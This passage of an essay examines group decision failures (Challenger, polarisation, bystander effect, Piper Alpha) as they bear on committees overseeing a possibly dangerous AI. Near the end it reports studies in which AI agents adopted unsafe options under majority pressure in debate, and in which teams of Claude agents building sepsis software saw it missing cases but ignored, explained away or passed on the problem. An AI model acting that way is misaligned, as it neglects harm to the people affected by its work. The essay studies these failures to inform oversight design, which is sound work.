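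Self-censorship is also common. Collins reports that in more than 500 mock jury trials, researchers never saw a juror volunteer information against the verdict they preferred. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, however, people choosing a pilot did repeat facts that went against their preference, but less often than facts that supported it. People may also stay quiet because they expect someone else to speak, which is a different problem from conformity.

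Groups can reduce these pressures without settling the argument about groupthink. Collins recommends the Delphi method, in which people write down their opinions and reasons anonymously before any discussion, read what the others wrote, and repeat the process over several rounds. But people who learn each other's preferences early may attend less to the facts, and Córdova and colleagues cite an experiment in which learning them early made group decisions worse. Overseers could avoid both problems by voting privately, listing everything they know, and revealing the votes only after discussing the list.

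### The decision to launch Challenger

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, was a miss in the terms used here. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch because cold weather might stiffen the rubber.

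According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, Thiokol's engineers and managers held a conference call with NASA officials. Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings on the coldest previous flight. NASA officials sharply challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's staff asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves.

Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had supported the engineers, changed his mind. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. When a NASA official asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed, nobody spoke.

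The case resembles a hidden profile as well as groupthink. The engineers showed that the rings had been damaged on a cold flight, but they had also been damaged on a warm one, so temperature did not seem to matter. The records of flights without damage would have made the pattern clear. The commission found that rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Nobody on the call put those figures together. The senior officials who gave final approval for the launch never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

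Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) coded statements in the commission's report and found that signs of groupthink increasingly outnumbered signs against it during the last day before the launch. The pressure on Lund and the silence at the end of the call match Janis's symptoms. But the commission focused on what went wrong, so its report was likely to contain many signs of groupthink.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the groupthink explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The people on the call were in three places, many of them were not close colleagues, and they had argued openly about the danger for hours. Vaughan traced the decision to events in the previous years. When engineers first found damage to the rings, they studied it and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return then made the next instance of damage look normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of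 deviance. By January 1986, the managers believed they were following the rules and applying accepted engineering standards.

Vaughan's account explains why intelligent people found the engineers' case weak, while groupthink better explains why Lund gave way and the others fell silent. Both could be true, but they suggest different precautions. If the problem was pressure in the meeting, NASA needed secret votes and a way for engineers to reach senior officials directly. If people had grown used to the damage over the years, a freer discussion among the same people might have reached the same answer. NASA would then have needed a temperature limit fixed in advance, or reviewers who had not approved the earlier flights.

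The default action also changed during the call from delay to launch, so uncertainty favoured launching when it should have favoured a delay. Boisjoly told the commission that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was unsafe.

It is unclear whether one person would have done better. Lund would apparently have stopped the launch if he had decided alone after hearing the engineers, but the executive who told him to think like a manager would have let it go ahead.

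### Do groups persist longer with a failing project?

People who have approved a project often put more into it when it goes badly, a tendency called escalation of commitment. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students playing executives chose which of two company divisions should receive research money. After learning how their division had done, they divided another $20 million between the two.

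Students whose own choice had failed gave their division about $13 million of the new money. Those whose choice had succeeded gave about $9 million, as did students who learned that somebody else's choice had failed. Failure led to heavier spending mainly when people were responsible for the original decision.

A group might abandon a failing choice if one member recognised the failure, or commit to it further if its members justified the decision to each other. The evidence is mixed. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) repeated Staw's experiment with groups and individuals. Groups responsible for the failing choice also gave it more money than groups that were not, but on average groups escalated about as much as individuals. Whyte (1993) asked individuals and groups whether to continue failing projects that had already cost a great deal, and the groups chose to continue more often. Whyte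 attributed this to discussion strengthening whatever view most members start with, an effect that can also make a group bolder or more cautious than its members.

*Group deliberation* lists escalation among the failings that groups make worse, but warns that many of its entries rest on single studies. The experiments give good reason to expect groups to escalate, but weaker reason to think they do so more than individuals. The participants were also students with no real money or reputation at stake. Executives who have spent years on an AI model and promised it to customers might find it harder to admit a mistake, whether they decide alone or together.

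In Staw's comparison, students who inherited a bad choice did not put extra money into it. This suggests that a company could let a person or group that did not approve an AI's release decide whether to stop it. They would know less about the system than the team that built it, but they could question that team and read its records without giving it a vote.

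## Do groups take greater risks than individuals?

Whyte's explanation of escalation, that discussion strengthens the view most members start with, comes from research on risk. Experiments in the 1960s suggested that groups take greater risks than their average member. Belovicz and Finch (1971) note in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon* that before this research, people commonly believed a group would be more cautious than its members or would settle near their average. That belief implied that a committee overseeing an AI would at least restrain its boldest member.

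### The risky shift

James Stoner discovered the effect in his master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961). He gave male graduate students of industrial management a set of choice dilemmas, each between a safe option and a riskier but more rewarding one. In one dilemma, an engineer can keep a secure job or join a new company that may fail. The students stated the lowest probability of the company proving financially sound that they would accept before advising the engineer to join, so a lower figure meant a greater willingness to take risks. They answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas in groups until they agreed on a figure.

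Sunstein (2000) reports in *Deliberative Trouble?* that 12 of the 13 groups shifted towards risk. They agreed on lower figures than their median member had chosen alone, and the members' private opinions moved the same way. The shift was largest on dilemmas where members had already leaned strongly towards risk, and small or absent where their initial answers were near the middle of the scale.

In *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962), Wallach, Kogan and Bem found the same effect with 12 dilemmas. Discussion made both the group's decisions and the members' later private decisions riskier, and the change was still there two to six weeks later. People who did not discuss the dilemmas showed no such change.

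Advice to an imaginary engineer has no consequences for the person who gives it, so *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (Bem, Kogan and Wallach, 1963) used decisions with actual risks and payoffs. Groups still took more risk than individuals. Groups also took more risk in *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences* (1963), where a bad outcome meant physical pain and lost money.

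In his thesis, *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, David Runyan had groups choose a gamble on behalf of an outsider. The groups took about as much risk for a real person as for a hypothetical one, but they took more risk when their decision was advisory than when it was binding. Groups of friends also took more risk than groups of strangers. A committee that advises on whether to stop an AI may therefore take more risk than one whose decision is final.

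Belovicz and Finch objected that nearly all the evidence came from a single questionnaire, the choice dilemmas. The general claim that groups take greater risks than individuals did not hold for other questions.

### Why some groups become more cautious

Groups reliably became more cautious on some dilemmas. Sunstein gives the examples of whether to marry and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Shared responsibility, which Bem and colleagues had proposed as the cause of the risky shift, cannot alone explain these cautious shifts.

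In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues had individuals and groups bet on one of two events, and changed the odds while keeping the average payoffs constant. Groups were more cautious than individuals when the events' probabilities were 60% and 40%, but tended to take more risk when the probabilities were 80% and 20%.

Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) found that the shift was not specific to risk. In their experiment, described in Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, 140 male secondary-school students in France discussed President de Gaulle and Americans. The students began with a favourable view of de Gaulle and an unfavourable view of Americans, and discussion strengthened both. According to EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni concluded that such shifts are likely when a subject matters personally to the people discussing it.

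Discussion moves a group's members further in the direction they already lean, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Risky and cautious shifts are both examples. The name is slightly misleading, because the members usually end up closer together rather than split into two camps. They settle at a more extreme point than their original average, whereas simple conformity would bring them to the average itself.

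"Extreme" here only means further from the group's starting position, so polarisation may move a group closer to the truth or further from it. Two committees that start slightly on either side of neutral could study the same AI and end up with very different views.

### Two explanations and the evidence for them

According to persuasive-arguments theory, groups polarise because of the arguments their members hear in discussion. A group that leans towards leaving an AI running will probably know more arguments for doing so than for stopping it. Each member has thought of only some of those arguments, so during the discussion members hear new reasons for the view they already hold.

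Social-comparison theory attributes a group's shift towards more or less risk to how its members want to appear to others and to themselves. For example, an overseer may take pride in being calm about false alarms. If everyone else turns out to be just as calm, the overseer has to become calmer to stand out. In a safety team that admires vigilance, the same motive would push people towards stopping the AI.

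People shift after merely learning what others think, as social comparison implies, but Sunstein reports that this shift is only about half as large as the one discussion produces. Groups also shift when they discuss a dilemma without first revealing their positions, which suggests that the arguments have an effect of their own.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tested the two theories against each other in experiments with 455 undergraduates, using groups that each contained two opposing camps. If people compared themselves mainly with their own camp, discussion should move the camps further apart. If they responded to arguments, discussion should bring the camps together, because each would hear reasons it had not considered. The camps moved much closer together. The usual polarisation also occurred, but it was small in comparison.

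In a 1986 review, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute to polarisation and that persuasive arguments usually have the larger effect. Later work added other causes. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) lists corroboration, in which people become more confident, and so more extreme, because others agree with them. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members stated their own views and how often they heard other people's. Repeating a view made people more extreme, especially in groups whose members took up each other's arguments.

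Polarisation is sometimes the correct response to evidence, depending on which of these causes produced it. The five overseers who each knew of one warning sign should have become more worried after pooling what they knew. But if five overseers have all read the same report, repeating its main point to each other gives them no new evidence, though it may make them more certain.

### Mock juries and punitive damages

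Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, tested the effect of discussion on a larger scale. They assigned more than 3,000 jury-eligible people to more than 500 mock juries. The juries considered punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment on top of any compensation. Each juror made a private judgment before the jury deliberated. The researchers collected judgments both in dollars and on a scale of how severe the punishment should be.

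Deliberation polarised juries' ratings in the usual way, raising high ratings and lowering low ones. Juries' dollar awards, however, were systematically higher than those their median members favoured. Sunstein reports that in 27% of cases the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured before deliberation.

A jury that averaged its members' figures would also tend to exceed their median, because a few very large figures can pull the average well above it. But averaging would not normally produce an award as high as the highest member's figure. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the increase to what they call a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also made the dollar awards more erratic.

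The study shows that a group's decision can be more extreme than almost any of its members wanted. It does not show that deliberation made juries less accurate, because no one can say what the correct awards were. The same kind of asymmetry could affect a committee overseeing an AI. Members may find it hard to argue against caution if their company fears a scandal, or for caution if it fears falling behind a competitor.

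### Five overseers with different limits

Suppose five overseers accept the same estimate of the chance that an AI is dangerous and differ only in how much danger they will tolerate. Their limits, the chances of danger at which they would stop the AI, are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. Suppose also that discussion moves every limit by 10 percentage points in the direction the majority already leans. That number is only an illustration, and a real discussion would probably also bring the limits closer together.

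If the estimate is 27%, two members want to stop the AI and three want to leave it running. The group leans towards continuing, so discussion raises the limits to between 30% and 50%. If the estimate is 33%, three want to stop it, so discussion lowers the limits to between 10% and 30%.

| | Group inclined to continue | Group inclined to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of danger | 27% | 33% |
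| Votes to stop before discussion | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Limits after discussion | 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% | 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% |
| Votes to stop after discussion | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Estimate after later evidence | 38% | 22% |
| Votes to stop with the original limits | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Votes to stop with the new limits | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A difference of six percentage points in the estimate turned two nearly even splits into opposite unanimous decisions. Anyone who saw only the final votes would think the evidence was much clearer than it was.

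Under majority rule, polarisation does not change the immediate decision in this example, because it only strengthens the side that was already winning. It can change the decision under other voting rules. If two votes are enough to stop the AI, the group on the left would have stopped it before the discussion but leaves it running afterwards. A low voting threshold lets a worried minority stop the AI only if its members are still worried when they vote. If deleting the AI takes four votes, the group on the right would not have deleted it before the discussion but deletes it afterwards.

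Polarisation also changes the majority's decision once new evidence arrives. In the group on the left, later tests raise the estimate to 38%. Four of the original limits are below that figure, but only two of the new ones are, so the AI keeps running. If it is dangerous, polarisation has caused a miss. In the group on the right, later tests lower the estimate to 22%. Only one member would originally have stopped the AI at 22%, but three now would, so the group stops it. If the AI is safe, polarisation has caused a false alarm.

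If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the example of the five warning signs, the right limit is about 4.8%, and all five overseers were too tolerant before the discussion. Polarisation towards stopping would then bring them closer to the right limit, but the discussion would have moved them in the same direction even if the two errors had been almost equally bad.

A company could guard against some of this by having overseers write down their limits before they meet. If the limits have changed by the end of the meeting, the chair can ask what new evidence justifies the change.

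### When groups polarise less

Overseers who work for the same company may be especially prone to polarisation. Sunstein reports that groups are more likely to polarise when their members are conscious of a shared identity, and thinks extreme shifts are more likely when like-minded people meet regularly without hearing opposing views. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a public event in Colorado where liberals and conservatives discussed three political issues, and the liberals moved further left and the conservatives further right.

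Groups can avoid polarisation, however. *The Empty Chair* cites more recent work in which discussion with the right structure made even like-minded groups less extreme. Sunstein gives the example of political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which diverse groups receive materials that present competing claims on each issue and do not systematically polarise. The findings on undergraduates in opposing camps also suggest that a committee with people on both sides is safer than one whose members all lean the same way, provided that each side has arguments the other has not heard.

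### Do groups of AI agents polarise?

A company might ask several AI agents to discuss whether another AI is safe, but these agents do not necessarily polarise as people do. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) measured how far discussion moved groups of agents towards the positive end of an opinion scale. The average shift across 24 configurations was close to zero, at −0.09 points. None of the rules added to the agents' behaviour clearly increased polarisation, and pressure to conform reduced it. But the result was sensitive to wording, and one way of describing the agents' profiles gave a shift of −0.44 points.

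Agents can still change their judgments when they talk. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three language models that discussed moral dilemmas became more willing than single models to break a moral rule to get a better overall result. Wan, Wu and colleagues found in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) that agents' positions converged during discussion while up to 72% of the important facts dropped out of it. The agents' final positions stayed close to the underlying model's original leanings, so their agreement was poor evidence that they had learned from each other.

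Conformity is the clearest danger in these experiments. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) tested agents on 700 cases that required a safety decision. Without social pressure, the agents never adopted the unsafe option. After one round of debate, they adopted it in 91% of cases when a majority favoured it, and in 83% when the agents arguing for it sounded highly confident. By the third round, the figure under majority pressure had fallen to 23%, but only because 76% of the responses were too garbled to read. A method designed to counter social pressure kept unsafe choices to 2% or less in every round.

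## Does shared responsibility keep people from acting?

All the members of a committee may see that an AI is dangerous and still leave it running, because each expects someone else to raise the alarm. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It is a separate problem from conformity, because members can all judge correctly and still fail to act.

### The seizure experiment

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had watched from their apartments during the murder of Kitty Genovese, and that none had called the police. Manning, Levine and Collins later questioned that account, but it led the psychologists Darley and Latané to study how people behave when others could also help. In their experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students sat alone in separate rooms and took turns talking over an intercom about college life. One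 speaker, actually a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help.

Only one microphone worked at a time, so students could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people each student believed were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the seizure ended | Average response time |
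|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Conformity cannot explain these differences, because no student knew how the others had reacted. Indifference is also a poor explanation, because students who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about whether to help. Students who believed others were listening said afterwards that this had made no difference to them, so overseers on a committee might not notice the effect in themselves.

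### One person's response and the group's

The victim needs only one person to help. If each of *n* people helps with probability *P*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>n</sup>. At the rates in the table, having more listeners almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance, so the victim would have had about an 85% chance of getting help before the seizure ended, whether one, two or five people were listening.

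Having more listeners did not make up for the delay. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into a seizure, a single listener would have helped about half the time and a group of five would not have helped at all.

Later studies mostly confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise faster and more clearly. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, as most committee members would.

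The presence of others can discourage people from helping much more when the danger is mild than when it is serious. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment in which participants witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of people who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those who had company did. When he was large, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company helped. If two people had each responded independently at the rates for those with company, at least one would have helped in 12% of the mild cases, far below the rate for a person alone, and in 64% of the dangerous ones, above the rate for a person alone. Early signs that an AI is dangerous, such as an odd pattern in a log, may be as ambiguous as the mild case, since they are less frightening than a violent man.

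*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, 16 bystanders were present and about four intervened, so most did not. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. However, these were open conflicts in which people could see each other's reactions, and the researchers counted even a calming gesture as an intervention.

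A group can be more likely to act than a lone individual even if each member is much less likely to act than that individual. If a lone overseer would stop a dangerous AI 80% of the time, five overseers would do about as well if each could stop it alone and independently did so 28% of the time.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game, the volunteer's dilemma, that shows how diffusion of responsibility can arise even among people who think carefully about what to do. In a version about AI, several overseers all know the system is dangerous, and any one of them can stop it. Stopping it is worth *b* to each overseer, whoever does it, but anyone who acts suffers a personal loss *c*, such as the anger of a chief executive. If *b* is greater than *c*, an overseer who is alone will always act, but in a group each would rather somebody else did.

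Let *q* be the probability that any one member waits. A member who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A member who waits gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 members all wait too, so waiting is worth *b* × (1 − *q*<sup>n − 1</sup>) on average. If everyone behaves alike, they settle at the point where acting and waiting are worth the same, which makes *q*<sup>n − 1</sup> equal to *c*/*b*. It follows that:

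**chance that nobody acts = (c / b)<sup>n / (n − 1)</sup>**

If the personal cost of acting is a tenth of the benefit, the results are:

| Members | Chance that a given member acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 9 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 10%. This is because members are willing to wait only if the others are reliable enough, which keeps the chance that all the others fail to act at 10% for any one member, whatever the group's size. Nobody acts only if that member also fails to act, and in a large group any one member is very unlikely to act.

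The seizure experiment fits this model fairly well. With *c*/*b* estimated from the 62% of students who helped when they believed one other person was listening, the model predicts that 21% would help when they believed four others were listening. The actual figure was 31%, but the difference is about one student in a group of 13. The model fits less well for students who believed they were the only listener. It predicts that all of them would help before the seizure ended, but 15% did not.

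The volunteer's dilemma makes a group less reliable when any one of its five members may stop an AI, but the group can still do better than an individual. Suppose each overseer independently notices a danger 80% of the time and is certain of it when they do. If everyone who noticed acted, the group would leave a dangerous AI running in only 0.03% of cases. If they reason as in the volunteer's dilemma, and the personal cost of acting is 10% of the benefit (*c*/*b* = 0.1), the figure rises to 5.6%, still well below the 20% for one overseer. The group does worse than the individual only if the cost exceeds about 28% of the benefit.

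A company could reduce the problem by making it easier to act. If the burden on a member of raising an alarm were only a hundredth of the benefit, the five overseers would all stay silent in about 0.3% of dangerous cases. The company could also name one person who must act, so that nobody has to guess who will. But if the others then stop looking for danger, the group is no better than that person, who misses 20% of dangerous cases. It would be safer to require the named person to respond to warnings from anyone, and to make warnings easy to give.

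### Votes that seem not to matter

Voting removes part of the dilemma, because nobody has to stop the AI alone. But members may put less thought into a vote they expect to make no difference. Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied how this expectation affects moral choices. They offered 252 people in Bonn €10 to agree to the killing of healthy young mice. Some people each decided alone whether one mouse would die. Others were in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one member took the money.

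Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards. In a second experiment, people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer, and any one member of a group could destroy the whole group's donation. Among individuals, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When participants unexpectedly got to choose again, the share who did so rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among individuals. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in the later journal article of the same title, also report the effect in both experiments.

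People's choices depended on how much they thought their decision mattered. In the mouse experiment, 17 people in groups expected everyone else to spare the mice, which would have made their own choice decisive. Only one of them took the money. People might have reported beliefs that excused what they had already done, but uninvolved observers in the charity experiment gave similar estimates.

All the mice in the groups died, compared with 46% of those whose fate one person decided. The main reason was the rule that let one person condemn all of a group's mice, rather than diffusion of responsibility. Even if group members had taken the money only as often as individuals did, at least one member of a group of eight would have taken it more than 99% of the time. Similarly, if a committee must be unanimous to stop an AI, one member can prevent it from doing so.

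The voting rule also affects how often an overseer's vote is decisive. On a panel of five steady overseers who vote honestly about a dangerous AI, one member's vote decides the outcome 15% of the time under majority rule, but only 2.6% of the time if two votes are enough to stop the AI. The two-vote rule catches more dangerous systems, but each member's vote matters less often, so each has less reason to work hard.

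The lower threshold still protects better against members who do not do the work. If two of the five never read the evidence and always vote to leave the AI alone, a majority rule requires all three of the others to recognise the danger, and the panel misses 49% of dangerous systems. If two votes are enough, it misses 10%.

Overseers gain nothing comparable to €10 from leaving an AI running, and they may care more about the result than students care about a mouse. But reading hundreds of pages of test results takes time, and a committee member who expects the others to read them carefully has an excuse to skim.

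### Sharing the blame

People may join groups partly to protect themselves if things go wrong. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (El Zein and Bahrami, 2020) reports two experiments on how losses and regret affected people's willingness to decide alone or with others. El Zein and Bahrami concluded that a group can take some of the regret and responsibility off its members. This may make overseers careless, but it may also give them the courage to make a right but unpopular decision.

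Stopping a profitable AI can make an overseer many enemies the same day, while the harm it prevented may never be visible. If a selfish overseer values stopping the AI at 10 units but expects 15 units of blame for it, they will leave it running. If five such overseers decide together and share the blame equally, each suffers only 3 units, and all five will favour stopping it.

Responsibility can also make people doubt sound judgments. The University of Zurich's *Deciding for others* describes research in which people responsible for others became less confident but no less competent. It suggests shared accountability as a possible remedy. An overseer who correctly sees a danger but lacks the confidence to act might therefore do better if colleagues shared the decision.

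Sharing blame helps a group stop an AI only if fear of blame was holding its members back. Members also share the blame for failing to stop a dangerous system, so they may feel safer leaving one running. Being in a group doesn't reduce a member's concern for the people the AI might hurt, and members with that concern can give it more weight when they have less blame to fear. Studying the evidence still takes each member the same effort, so with less blame to fear, members without that concern have less reason to do it.

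Sharing guilt can make people more willing to make bad decisions as well as brave ones. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on a moral transgression and found that people voted for it more often when it needed more votes to pass. This held even for votes that decided the outcome, so people were not just relying on the others to decide. They seemed to find the act easier when others shared the guilt.

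A company could try announcing every shutdown as the decision of the whole committee, while giving each member a separate part of the evidence to check and report on. Members would then have some protection from angry customers, but none could assume that someone else would check their part.

### Piper Alpha and unclear authority

People sometimes fail to act because nobody has told them whether the decision is theirs. To an observer, this looks like diffusion of responsibility, but it has a different cause and may need a different remedy. The fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on July 6, 1988, shows why the two are hard to tell apart.

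An explosion at about 10 p.m. started a fire on the Piper Alpha platform, and its own production stopped. But oil and gas kept flowing in through pipelines from nearby platforms, which made the fire almost impossible to stop. According to Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha*, the crews of these platforms did not shut down production when they heard of the emergency, because their companies had pressed them to keep it going.

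According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, the gas pipeline to the Tartan platform ruptured at about 10:20 p.m., a line carrying gas from the Frigg field at about 10:50, and the line to the Claymore platform at about 11:20. The Tartan line initially released about three tonnes of gas a second. Only 61 of the 226 people on board survived, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. An immediate shutdown elsewhere would not have removed all the fuel, because the pipelines already held large amounts of oil and gas.

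A public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen investigated the Piper Alpha disaster. According to BTW Media, Piper Alpha's manager had no direct power to shut down the connected platforms, whose operators controlled their own production. Because the platforms were physically connected but had separate chains of authority, they needed clear and rehearsed rules for a major accident on a neighbouring platform.

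To distinguish the two problems, we can imagine that only one other platform had been connected to Piper Alpha. If its manager would then have shut it down at once, the presence of other managers prevented action, and the problem was diffusion of responsibility. But company pressure to keep producing and the lack of a clear rule would have affected a single manager in much the same way. Piper Alpha is therefore better evidence for the danger of unclear authority, and of serious personal consequences for acting, than for the bystander effect.

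Diffusion of responsibility is a more plausible explanation for the earlier failures that Cullen found. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that scale would have blocked many of the outlets in the platform's fire-fighting water system, a long-standing problem that the operator had not finished fixing. According to BTW Media, Cullen also found that official inspections had not exposed obvious weaknesses. The operator and the inspectors may each have relied on the other to catch problems, but poor work by both would have had the same result.

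Similar gaps could arise with an AI that one company develops, another hosts in its data centres and a third uses in its products. The other two might each be able to stop the system on their own equipment but wait for the developer to give the order. Naming the company that must act first may help if the problem is diffusion of responsibility. If the problem is a lack of authority, the companies also need an agreement that lets one of them order a stop on another's equipment.

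### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Researchers can vary responsibility and authority more easily in teams of AI agents than on an oil platform. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents trained to behave well individually can still behave badly as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause by giving the same tasks to single agents and teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

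In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but they could not do both. The safety score was the share of cases the software caught. Some agents did the whole job alone, and others worked in teams in which a manager divided it among eight programmers.

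The teams' software scored lower on safety than the single agents' with all five models. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for the other two. In another task, agents built a system to recommend news articles. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Teams again did worse, by three to 17 points, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

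Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to search the agents' transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software, discover that it was missing cases and try to fix it. Some agents saw the problem and ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and attempted a fix.

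The same behaviour explained only about a sixth of the gap in the news task, and that result was not statistically significant. The researchers also observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the analysis does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

They then tried several remedies. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the average safety score compared with an ordinary team, in percentage points:

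| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with one programmer as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it, with a document that set out the safety requirements. This combination more than closed the average gap in the sepsis task and closed about two thirds of the gap in the news task. The safety lead alone was much less reliable and had almost no average effect in the news task. The document seemed to work differently, by making the agents' individual decisions more cautious without making them test the software more often.

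Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem it saw, including in other programmers' work, did not reliably help either. In the sepsis task, making all eight programmers responsible was less effective than making one responsible, even though all eight had clear permission to act. This helps to separate the effect of diffused responsibility from that of unclear authority.

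In a third set of tasks, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, ordinary teams scored lower on ethics than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command, with authority over the team, raised the score above the single agent's.

Unlike members of a committee deciding whether to stop an AI, each programmer on the software teams worked on one piece and might never have seen the whole. The teams are more like a company in which separate groups monitor an AI's network traffic, test results and user complaints. The experiments suggest that such a company should make one person responsible for checking the whole system, with the authority to act on problems in any group's area. The teams' results count as errors only if the single agent balanced safety and cost correctly. That assumption is reasonable in the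 sepsis task, where the instructions said a missed case would be fatal.

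## What happens when groups and individuals are given the same task?

After serving as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, the economist Alan Blinder thought that its interest-rate committee was slow to change course. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000; published in a journal in 2005), Blinder and Morgan tested whether groups are slower than individuals and whether they decide better. They had the same students do a task alone and in groups of five, so differences in ability could not explain the results.

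### Urns and interest rates

In one experiment, students drew from an electronic urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue balls. Before one of the first ten draws, the mix changed to either 70% red or 70% blue, and students had to say which. Nothing on the screen marked the change, so they had to judge when they had seen enough to answer, with a limit of 40 draws. They received 40 points per round, plus 60 for a correct answer, and lost one point for every draw between the change and their answer.

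In the other experiment, students set the interest rate in a simulated economy for 20 quarters. At some point in the first ten, a lasting shock pushed unemployment up or down, and random noise made it hard to spot. Students scored points for keeping unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%, with a small penalty each time they changed the rate.

| | Individuals | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: average score | 83.7 | 86.8 |
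| Urn: wrong colour | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| Urn: draws between the change and the answer | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Interest rates: average score | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Interest rates: first move in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Interest rates: quarters between the shock and the first move | 2.45 | 2.30 |

Groups made about a third fewer errors than individuals in both experiments, and they needed about as much evidence before acting. Blinder and Morgan did not time the decisions, but they were sure that groups took longer.

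Practice accounts for part of the groups' lead. Excluding the first ten rounds of each arrangement reduced the groups' lead in accuracy in the urn task from 5 percentage points to 2.9. In the interest-rate task, students who returned to playing alone after working in a group scored about 3% higher than when they first played alone.

Groups also did much worse than Condorcet's theorem predicts for five independent voters. If each voter is wrong 15.7% of the time, the majority should be wrong only 3% of the time, but the groups chose the wrong colour more than three times as often. This is probably because all five members saw the same draws, which sometimes favoured the wrong colour by chance.

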